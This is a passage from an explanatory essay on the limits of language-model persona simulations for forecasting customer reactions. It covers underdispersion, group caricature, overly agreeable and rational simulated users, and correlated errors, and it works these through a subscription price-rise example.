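Companies already sell simulations of this kind. Artificial Societies' *How Companies Simulate Stakeholder Reactions Before Launch* describes networks of 300 to over 5,000 personas that represent groups such as journalists, investors or customers. The company surveys the personas on a topic, then shows them competing messages and measures how their opinions change.

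Its example is a project for the advisory firm Teneo, whose client was about to launch a new technology strategy. Artificial Societies simulated 1,364 Washington policymakers, 1,526 technology leaders and 2,381 members of the public, and tested six messages on them. In under three weeks, it collected 189,756 responses and picked the strongest message for each audience.

The case study has exactly 36 responses for each of its 5,271 personas. Extra answers reduce noise but not bias, so the large number of responses is weaker evidence than it seems. Artificial Societies gives no accuracy figure in the case study and does not compare the simulated reactions with real ones. It also doesn't explain how the connections between the personas affected the results.

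| Simulation | Largest size | Comparison with real people |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 1 million | 198 Twitter cascades, with an error of around 30% and chains that were too short |
| Carnegie Mellon | About 13,000 | One normal graduation ceremony, judged by the emergency team |
| Artificial Societies' Teneo project | 5,271 | None in the case study |

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed the academic research on these simulations and found that validation remained a key weakness there too. A buyer should ask for the forecasts that the seller recorded before real launches, including the wrong ones, alongside what people then did.

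### Possible events and their probabilities

Group simulations are most useful for finding chains of events that nobody had thought of. Suppose the agent simulates the price email 50 times. In one run, a long-standing subscriber finds an old help page that promised early customers the same price for life. She posts a screenshot, other early customers join in, and the purchasing manager of the company with 300 accounts cites it when asking for a discount.

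The business can check whether that help page exists. If it does, the business should deal with the promise before sending either draft, whether the chain appeared in one run or thirty. If it doesn't, the language model made it up, and the check took a few minutes.

If 10 of 50 runs end in a backlash, the agent shouldn't report a 20% chance of one, because a different persona format or model might have produced 2 such runs or 40. Another thousand runs would only show more precisely how often this setup produces a backlash.

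It takes many real outcomes to correct an estimated chance of backlash. A price rise would pass quietly 80% of the time if the true chance of a backlash were 20%, and 98% of the time if it were 2%, so one quiet price rise barely helps distinguish the two. The 20% estimate would look implausible only after about 20 quiet price rises in a row, which would happen about 1% of the time if the estimate were right (0.8²⁰). Few businesses have raised their prices 20 times under similar conditions.

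Ye and colleagues argue that a simulation used to suggest ideas needs only modest checks, while one used to choose a policy needs the most thorough ones. Comparing possible actions falls somewhere in between. If draft A leads to more simulated backlashes than draft B across several models, persona formats and feeds, that is some reason to prefer draft B. If the ranking changes when the agent turns a paragraph into a list, the simulation gives no reason to prefer either.

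## Reading the spread of answers: missing dissent and exaggerated groups

A backlash needs only a few very angry customers to start it, and a simulation tends to leave out exactly those people. Even when it gets the average reaction right, its answers are usually too similar to one another. This is called underdispersion, and one can measure it by comparing standard deviations:

dispersion ratio = standard deviation of simulated answers / standard deviation of real answers

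A ratio below 1 means the simulated answers are underdispersed. The ratio was below 1 on nearly every outcome for the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024) had already reported too little variation in ChatGPT's answers to opinion surveys.

### How 600 cancellations disappear

Suppose 3% of every type of customer, including heavy users and people who joined last month, would cancel after the price email. That makes 600 cancellations among 20,000 customers. If the model gives every persona's most likely answer, which is to stay, the forecast will include none of them.

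Language models normally choose their answers with some randomness, so a reaction rarely disappears this completely. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. If the model gives cancelling a probability of p and staying a probability of 1 − p, then at temperature T it will choose cancelling with probability:

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, a reaction to which the model assigns a 3% probability appears 3% of the time. At 0.5, it appears about 0.1% of the time, so the simulation forecasts 19 cancellations instead of 600. At 2, it forecasts about 3,000. No setting is reliably correct, because the model's probability may be wrong to begin with, and post-training often concentrates it on a few answers.

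*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), written for the survey company Verasight, compared real polling data with simulated respondents. About 3% of real respondents chose "don't know", but the models almost never did, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025).

Running more simulations doesn't solve this. To have a 95% chance of seeing a reaction at least once, the agent needs about 3/p independent draws:

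| Real frequency | Customers out of 20,000 | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 600 | 99 |
| 1% | 200 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20 | about 3,000 |

If the business interviewed 99 randomly chosen customers and none planned to cancel, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of all its customers did. The same result from 99 simulated customers is much weaker evidence. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would produce no cancellations in 99 replies about 91% of the time, even if the real rate were 3%.

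### The angriest customers

Underdispersion does the most damage at the extremes. Suppose that customers' anger about the email, on a scale from 0 to 10, follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulation gets the mean exactly right, but its standard deviation is 0.6:

| Anger score | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
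| Above 4 | 3,173 | 956 |
| Above 5 | 455 | 9 |
| Above 6 | 27 | 0 |

If everyone above 5 contacts the support desk and each case takes 20 minutes, the business needs about 150 hours of support time, but based on the simulation, it would plan for three hours.

One possible source of the missing variation is that many different people fit the same persona. The total variation has two parts:

total variance = variance between the personas' averages + average variance within a persona

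In this example, the averages for different personas might have a standard deviation of 0.6, while the people who fit any one persona differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.8. The total variance is then 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. An agent that records only a typical answer for each persona loses the variation within personas, which can be large because personas capture very little of people's particular reactions to a question.

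### Alike within groups, too different between them

But simulations often exaggerate the differences between groups. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) gave models the profiles of survey respondents and tested whether these "digital twins" could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. One chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

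The second error is a false consensus, in which a simulated population agrees much more than the real one does. Both errors can have the same cause. Here is what happens if every persona gives the most likely answer for its group:

| | Long-standing customers | New customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real: "the rise is unfair" | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Simulated: "the rise is unfair" | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
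| Real: would stay | 96% | 88% | 8 points |
| Simulated: would stay | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A modest disagreement about fairness becomes a complete split, with everyone in each group giving the same answer. The gap in cancellations disappears, although in reality new customers are three times as likely to cancel. A temperature of 0.5 has a milder effect, doubling the fairness gap to about 20 points and shrinking the cancellation gap to less than 2. The same simulation can therefore exaggerate differences between groups in opinion and hide differences in a rare behaviour.

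Accurate overall results can hide these problems. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that simulated answers were only about four points off on overall approval of Donald Trump. But opinion among Hispanic and Black respondents was off by roughly 15 points on average, and errors for small subgroups reached 30. Combining the groups partly cancels errors in opposite directions. Pew and Verasight both survey real people, so they have an interest in finding that simulations can't replace human respondents, but academic studies have also found large errors for groups.

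Even a correct overall spread is no guarantee. Suppose that half of the 20,000 customers are over 50:

| | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Average anger, over 50 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Average anger, 50 or under | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of all customers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anger above 5, over 50 | about 370 | about 230 |
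| Anger above 5, 50 or under | about 80 | 0 |

The dispersion ratio for all customers is exactly 1 because the exaggerated gap between the groups offsets the missing variation within each group. An agent that checked only this ratio might prepare a special apology for older customers and nothing for the 80 furious younger ones. The agent should calculate the ratio separately for each group.

### Measuring caricature

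A caricature is a simulated group member who shows the group's supposed traits more strongly than its real members do. When answers are numbers, the exaggeration can be measured by dividing the simulated gap between two groups by the real gap. In the example above, the ratio is 1.6 / 0.6, or about 2.7, so the simulated gap between the age groups is nearly three times the real one.

Free-text replies need a different measure. One method compares a persona's replies about a subject with an unspecified person's replies about the same subject, and with the persona's replies when given no particular subject. If a program can easily tell the persona's replies from the unspecified person's, the persona has changed the replies. If they also rely heavily on words the persona uses whatever the subject, they are probably a caricature. For example, a simulated pensioner might answer every question about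 the price email by mentioning grandchildren and a fixed income, while real pensioners mostly ask when the new price starts.

Researchers have also put nine varied questions to language models playing members of demographic groups and to real members of those groups. The models' replies varied less than the real members' replies. The models also misportrayed the groups, sometimes sounding more like an outsider's idea of a member than like an actual member. One explanation is that people seldom state their identity when they write online, so much of the text that names a group is written by outsiders.

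A caricature may be hard to notice because it sounds plausible. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) recommends checking whether the simulated differences between groups fit what experts in the subject already know, before paying for a large comparison with people. The support staff could do this for the price email in an afternoon. They would catch a strange result but miss a stereotype they share.

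### When the overall average is better

If simulated groups are this unreliable, it may be better to ignore group differences. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested this using ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Three leading models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Using the survey's overall average for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group.

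A forecast for a specific group can easily be less accurate than the overall average. Suppose that 5% of all customers complain, and the real figure for customers over 50 is 7%. Using 5% for this group gives an error of two points, so a group-specific forecast is more accurate only if it falls between 5% and 9%. A forecast of 10% correctly puts older customers above the average, but its error is three points, so ignoring age would be more accurate. More generally, when the overall average is right, adjusting it for a group makes the forecast worse if the adjustment is in the wrong direction or more than twice the group's real difference from the average.

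The average has an advantage, as in the tests by Ahn and colleagues, because it comes from real answers to the same question. But the result still means that a detailed breakdown by age or income can add error while appearing to add information.

The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. A business that relied on such forecasts could misjudge the customers for whom an extra $2 a month matters most.

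#### No single correction fits

Ratto found that models exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others, so an agent can't correct the differences by shrinking them all by the same factor. The models also rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and on some questions, different models distorted the same group in different ways.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models mostly made groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto found almost the opposite on certain questions, where models erased differences in access to services and other lived experience but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. *Beyond the Mean*, which used a survey about COVID-19 misinformation, also found that the links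 between people's characteristics and their simulated answers were too weak, whereas Suchecki and Florès found such links to be far too strong.

Giving each group's most likely answer could explain part of this disagreement, since it widens gaps between groups on evenly divided questions and closes them on lopsided ones. It can't explain why a difference reverses, or why two models distort the same group differently on the same question. Those errors suggest that the models have learned false generalizations about the groups.

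An agent can test which details its forecast depends on. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used counterfactual swaps, which change one demographic field in a persona and keep everything else the same. The models' answers changed with every field they received, even where the human data showed no such effect. The subscription business could simulate the price email twice with the same personas, changing only the customer's sex. If forecast cancellations go from 4% to 7%, but men and women left at the same rate after the last price rise, the agent should remove that field.

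The details recommended in the previous sections, such as a customer's plan and past complaints, are less prone to this problem because they describe what the customer has done, and the business can check their effect in its own records. Ratto's result concerns demographic groups, so it doesn't show that behavioural details are useless.

### Asking for a distribution

Asking for the probability of each reaction can recover the 600 missing cancellations. If the model's estimate is 3% for every persona, the total is 20,000 × 3% = 600, even though cancelling is nobody's most likely response. For anger, the agent would ask what share of the people who fit a persona would give each score, and pool the answers. This keeps the variation within personas as well as between them, so it could restore the full standard deviation of 1.

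Given the results of Ahnert and colleagues, this is probably the most useful remedy available. But rare reactions remain hard to forecast because small errors matter so much. If the model writes 5% when the true rate is 3%, the forecast includes 400 cancellations that won't happen.

The distribution can also be too wide. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2024) tested 39 models on multiple-choice survey questions. Much of the apparent difference between the models came from a preference for options in certain positions or with certain labels. Once the researchers corrected for this, the models tended to spread their answers evenly over the options, whatever the question. An even spread over accepting, complaining, cancelling and posting in public would put 5,000 subscribers in each category.

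This also made some models seem to represent particular groups, because a model that answers almost at random will look most like whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions, even if it contains no information about that group. The models in this study are now old, and a written estimate from a current model may be much better, but the agent should still shuffle the order of the options. It can also test the method on a question with a lopsided answer that the business already knows, such as how many customers complained last time. If the model gives a similar spread for every question, the agent can't use it to forecast reactions to a new email.

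### Sampling rare customers on purpose

Some strong reactions come mainly from a small group. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 customers, or 1%, have criticised the business in public before. A random set of 100 personas has a 37% chance of including none of them. The agent can instead draw 50 personas from these 200 critics and 50 from everybody else, then weight the results by the groups' real sizes:

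forecast = 0.01 × rate among critics + 0.99 × rate among everyone else

If the simulated chance of a public post is 30% for critics and 0.5% for the rest, the forecast is 0.795%, or 159 posts. Without the weights, the agent would average 30% and 0.5% and forecast 3,050 posts. A deliberately unbalanced sample is useful for seeing how critics might respond, but its unweighted total is not a valid forecast.

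The 1% has to come from the company's records. Letting a language model invent the customer base is risky, because biases in model-written personas have produced election forecasts far from the real results. The simulated rate for critics may also be inaccurate, since models are often less accurate for uncommon kinds of people, and substantially so for Black Republicans. Oversampling ensures that the rare group appears in the simulation, but doesn't make its answers realistic.

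Oversampling also doesn't help when a rare reaction comes from ordinary people. In the earlier example, 3% of every type of customer cancelled, so there was no type for the agent to oversample. The people who cancel may have lost a job last week or opened the email in a bad mood, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from those who stay. For this kind of reaction, the agent has to ask for probabilities.

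### A list of objections has no percentages

The agent can also ask the model for dissent: "Give ten reasons why a customer might be angry about this email." Or it can tell a persona to assume that it dislikes the email and explain why. Both prompts counter the model's tendency to give the most common reaction, and they can reveal real mistakes. One objection might be that customers who have just paid for a year won't know whether the extra $2 a month applies to them immediately. If the email is unclear about this, the agent should add a sentence to clarify it, however many customers are affected.

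The number of objections a model lists doesn't measure how many people will object. A model asked for ten reasons to object to an email will give ten, whether the email is terrible or harmless. Each objection also appears on the list once, whether 0.1% of customers would raise it or 30%. If a persona has been told to dislike the email, its answer shows what an angry customer might say, which is useful for writing a reply, but it doesn't show how likely that customer is to be angry.

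As with repeated runs of a group simulation, repeating the prompt doesn't estimate how many customers will be affected. If "you are punishing loyal customers" appears in 80 of 100 lists, the count measures how readily the model produces that complaint. People often write about loyalty when prices rise, so the model's training data contains many examples. An objection specific to this business, such as a conflict with an old invoice, might appear in only two lists and still affect 5,000 customers.

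The agent should get its probabilities from personas that have seen only the email, and use the list of objections to improve the draft. If it shows all ten objections to every persona before asking whether they would cancel, the forecast cancellation rate will probably rise, because real customers don't receive a list of reasons to leave along with the email.

To estimate how common an objection is, the agent needs a count from real customers. The business could search the messages it received after its last price rise. If 30 out of 20,000 customers asked whether an annual payment was still valid, 0.15% is a reasonable starting estimate for this email, adjusted for any change in the number of annual plans. The count will miss people who were confused but never wrote in. If an objection is new to this email, there is no past count, so the business would have to ask some customers or send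 the email to a small group first.

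## Checking for simulated people who are too agreeable and too rational

Simulated people can differ in many ways and still share a bias. A simulated subscriber may read the whole price email, thank the business for the notice, work out that $2 a month is affordable, and stay. Some real subscribers will do the same, but others will misread the starting date, send a two-word reply, or cancel in anger. If every persona leans towards patience and good sense, adding more personas won't produce those reactions.

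### How an assistant's habits could reach the people it plays

Post-training usually includes a stage in which the model writes replies, people or another model score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Helpful, polite and correct replies score well. Training also penalises the model for moving too far from the original text predictor, the base model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the result that this kind of training aims for:

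new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the base model gives a rude reply to the price email a probability of 20% and a polite one 80%. If the polite reply earns one more point of reward and β is 0.5, training multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4. The probability of the rude reply falls to:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 7.4) ≈ 3%

This improves the model's normal work, since an assistant shouldn't be rude. But the same network also writes the customer's lines when the model plays a customer. The formula doesn't show whether the politeness carries over to those lines, because a model could learn to be polite only when it speaks as the assistant.

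### The same models before and after post-training

One can test this by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, did so with transcripts of psychology experiments involving 208,021 participants. They measured the probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses.

Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison, across three families of open models. The average decline was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. It was larger in newer models, rising from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Telling the models a participant's age, education and other details made almost no difference.

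Post-trained models give less varied answers, and their most likely answer also matched people's choices less often than the base model's did. Less variety alone wouldn't cause that, so it can't be the whole explanation.

These results show that post-training reduces accuracy, but not which part of post-training causes the loss. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with different rewards.

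Shapira and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in 120 pairs of base and post-trained models. They tested predictions of 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But the post-trained models were better at predicting the first round, one-off games and choices between gambles. The researchers attribute this to post-trained models predicting behaviour that people approve of, which works until the players have a history and start to retaliate.

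By analogy, a simulation may be more accurate for a subscriber's first price rise than for the third in two years. The type of question also matters. *SimBench* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were more accurate than base models on questions where people mostly agree, but less accurate where people disagree.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that developers could avoid many of these problems by simulating people with base models, but base models are awkward to use. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, small changes to the end of the prompt cut the probability that base models assigned to valid answers from about 90% to below 10%. The companies behind most leading models also don't release the base versions.

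### 451 people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University measured how much simulated customers differ from real people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop while a language model plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent, then compared them with 31 simulators.

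They summarised the comparison in an index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six scores:

- Communication style, such as politeness and length.
- How much information the customer gives, and how early.
- Clarification, including questions and expressions of doubt.
- Reactions to errors, such as anger or a change of approach.
- How closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match its success rates with people, for tasks of similar difficulty.
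- How closely a language model's ratings of the conversations match people's ratings.

The first four compare how often people and simulators do something:

score = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (simulated rate + human rate)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 200 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the overall index, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

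| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, plus the order number if available, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for its help. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

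Simulated customers made the agent's job easier, which is a more serious problem for forecasting than their politeness, since a polite customer can still cancel. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, so a simulation could underestimate how often the agent will fail with people. The automatic check behind these figures is imperfect, since people considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, but it applied the same rules to both groups.

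Simulated customers are also too easily pleased. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-step scale. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) studied conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and learning. It found that simulated users gave purely positive feedback 99.6% of the time, compared with 25% for people. Simulated users also promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6% of conversations, compared with 13.6% for people. The people talked to a wider range of assistants, which may explain a little of the difference. A simulated subscriber's promise to update their card details is therefore weak evidence that real subscribers will update theirs.

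#### Why a stronger model may not help

Newer GPT models were better simulators, with the index rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Other families showed no such trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the small GPT-4o mini at 72.1.

Zhou and colleagues measured general capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A model gets a high rating by being a good assistant, which means being clear, complete and patient in a way that many customers are not. This probably explains part of the result, although the study didn't test it. Newer models have since replaced all the ones in the study, so the agent should measure its own simulator rather than assume that an upgrade has improved it.

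The participants were Americans, mostly native English speakers, who were acting out a task. Someone who has really lost money on a cancelled flight may be much angrier than they were. The researchers also measured politeness and frustration by matching words, which misses sarcasm.

### Customers whom the simulation fits worst

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the shop tasks from the same benchmark. The same agent had a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

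The comparison with people used 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With American participants it averaged 45.2%, but the two averages were close because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The average gap across difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

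Chance accounts for some of that gap, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. A task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences between groups, since the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results:

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
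|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. A business that tested its support agent only on simulated customers would overestimate how well the agent serves these groups.

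The simulation also misrepresented why conversations failed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people but 40.0% of those with simulated customers, who followed their instructions more precisely. A business relying on the simulation might focus on correcting the agent's mistakes when customers' misunderstandings were the more common problem.

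### Choices that are too sensible

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes work from 2024 in which models predicted people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. For example, a pair might offer $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The 60% chance has an expected value of 0.6 × $10 = $6, so somebody who always maximises expected value would take it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

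When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected value, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. Asking for an answer without reasoning made the predictions less rational but no more accurate. For GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation with people's choices was 0.60 without reasoning and 0.64 with it. GPT-4o came closer to human behaviour when asked to predict the choices of monkeys.

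People also tend to overestimate how rationally others choose. When Liu and colleagues asked models to infer what somebody wanted from what they had chosen, GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. Support staff who read the simulated replies may therefore find an overly sensible customer believable. They can spot missing facts, but to detect this fault they need to compare the replies with records of what customers did.

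Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but advanced large models often gave the rational answer on questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were also too rational.

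If the same holds for customers, a current model may predict fairly well whether people find $12 a month worth paying, but be better than real customers at working out what "from your next billing date" means.

### Digital twins that trust the health system

*Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 500 digital twins with those of 400 jurors in Philadelphia on a ten-question scale of distrust in the health care system. The twins averaged 2.80 and the jurors 3.18, on a range from 1 to 5 where higher means more distrust.

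The twins expressed less distrust on six questions and more on four. Most of the overall difference came from the three questions worded as favourable statements, such as "I receive high-quality medical care from the health care system". The twins' distrust averaged about 1.05 points lower on these three questions, but only 0.09 points lower on the other seven. A model that readily agrees with favourable statements would produce this pattern.

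But the twins were not modelled on the jurors. The jurors came from one city and answered for a study published in 2004, so real differences in opinion may explain part of the gap. The twins' answers also varied less on every question. A business that wants to know whether customers trust it should include unfavourable statements, such as "This company hides its fees", and check whether the simulated customers agree with those too.

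### Comparing the simulation with past records

The subscription business can look for both faults by simulating its last price rise:

1. Give the personas the old email and only the facts that the business had on the day it sent it.
2. Let each conversation continue past the first reply. Refusals and misunderstandings often appear only after the support desk has answered.
3. Mix the real and simulated messages, remove anything that identifies them, and have one person label complaints, refusals and misunderstandings in both.
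4. Compare the rates, using the same group of customers as the denominator each time.

An invented result might look like this:

| | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Complained, out of everyone who got the email | 6% | 2% |
| Refused a free month, out of those who got that offer after asking to cancel | 70% | 25% |
| Misunderstood the starting date, out of those who wrote in | 12% | 1% |
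| Switched to a cheaper annual plan, out of everyone offered it | 8% | 60% |

The first two rows suggest that the simulated customers are too agreeable, and the last two that they are too careful and rational. The gaps are too large to be explained by chance in a small sample. If 300 real customers were offered a free month, the standard error of the 70% figure would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or about 2.6 points.

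The agent should check these rates even if the simulation got total cancellations right, because the two faults can offset each other. Simulated customers rarely leave in anger, but those who hardly use the service may calculate that it isn't worth the money and leave, while similar real customers forget they are paying for it. The simulated and real groups might each lose 5% of their customers, but for different reasons. The error would then matter when the agent chooses between drafts, because explaining the price rise might calm an angry customer but remind a forgetful one to cancel.

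Records have gaps too, since a customer who misread the email and never wrote in doesn't appear in the third row. The true rate of misunderstanding is therefore unknown, but the comparison is still fair if it counts only the simulated customers who wrote in.

### Do hostile or confused personas repair it?

The obvious remedy is to tell some personas to be angry, impatient or confused. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks by prompting GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

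| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertain turns | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotional turns | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Similarity index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness improved, but the simulator expressed too much uncertainty and showed less emotion, even though it had been prompted to show more. The match with the agent's real success rates also got worse. A simulator can also show too much emotion. In another task, GPT-4o responded to a failed search by wondering whether it was "cursed with bad luck today", while the person playing the same customer apologised for not having the order number.

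A prompt that improves the simulation's fit for one group can also worsen it for another. Seshadri and colleagues told simulated customers to use polite phrases at most once or twice in a conversation. The fit improved by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but worsened by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customers a local name and city improved the fit for India by 7.9 points and worsened it for Kenya by 8.6. Shapira and colleagues found that "selfish" and "emotional" personas did not close the gap between post-trained and base models in the bargaining and negotiation games.

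Results are better when real conversations determine the personas. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes sets of personas, starting from four traits: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. The researchers scored each set on how human its conversations looked and how well it covered the range of real users, and a language model repeatedly rewrote the program to raise the score. Judges took the resulting simulated users for human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as standard simulated users.

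That test measures how simulated customers write, and one that writes convincingly may still make a decision a real customer wouldn't. In *TRACER* (2026), judges most often recognised simulated customers because they lacked human imperfections, such as typos, and gave too much information at once. A prompt can add typos to a simulated customer's messages without changing whether that customer decides to cancel.

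The business should therefore test its hostile personas on an outcome that it didn't use to design them. Suppose standard personas complain 2% of the time, hostile ones 80%, and real customers 6%. Making 5% of the personas hostile brings the total to about 6%, but the business chose 5% to get that result, so the match doesn't show that the personas are realistic. If 30% of real complainers went on to cancel and 90% of the hostile personas do, the business has replaced overly agreeable personas with unrealistically angry ones.

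The agent can also test the personas by changing the email. It can send the hostile ones a notice of a price cut and the confused ones a version with the starting date in large type on its own line. If they complain or misread it about as often as before, their reactions come from the persona prompt and can't help the business choose between drafts A and B.

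## Shared errors: many personas from one model, and the agent's own model as audience

Suppose the agent makes its personas as realistic as it can, asks 1,000 of them how angry the price email makes them, and reports the average with a margin of error. That margin will probably be far too narrow, because one model plays all 1,000 people. If the model wrongly treats $2 a month as too little to be angry about, every persona's answer will be too mild. This is a shared error, and adding more personas doesn't average it out.

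### How many people a simulated crowd is worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would be as informative as the ones the agent has:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of simulated people and ρ is the correlation of their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everybody makes the same error. Even a small correlation matters in a large crowd. With ρ = 0.1:

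| Simulated people | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 |

However many personas the agent adds, the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

If a typical persona's anger score is 1 point away from the real customers' average, an agent that treats 1,000 scores as independent will report a 95% margin of error of 0.06 points. The correct margin is about 0.62 points, ten times as wide.

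The agent can't detect a shared error from the simulated answers alone. If the error lowers every score by half a point, the scores still differ from one another as much as before. Low variety is a separate fault, and correcting it would not remove the shared error. To estimate ρ, the agent needs real people's answers to several similar questions.

Verasight, which sells surveys of human panels, tested whether a larger simulated crowd is more accurate. It drew simulated people from census records, gave them political attitudes predicted from about 15,000 real interviews, and asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each answer to 16 political questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the error had come only from sampling noise, it would have fallen to about 2.2. A random poll of about 35 people would have the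 same average error as the larger crowd on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, also found that simulated crowds are worth only tens of real people. They studied how many simulated answers one can use before the margin of error becomes misleading. Suppose 40% of real customers think the price rise is unfair, but 60% of simulated customers do. Ten simulated answers would give a range of roughly 30% to 90%, wide enough to include the true figure. With a thousand answers, the range would narrow to 57% to 63% and no longer include it.

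Huang and colleagues looked for the largest number of simulated answers they could use while their confidence intervals still included the human average about as often as they should. They used this number to estimate how many real respondents each of eight models was worth. GPT-4o did best on opinion questions, at about 58 respondents. On schoolchildren's answers to maths questions, every model was worth about 20 or fewer.

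Repeating a simulation doesn't reveal a shared error either. Jahn and colleagues ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people and in parallel with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, which produced 21 synthetic datasets. *Consistently Wrong*, a summary on the research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), reports that the synthetic datasets reproduced themselves much better than they reproduced the human data.

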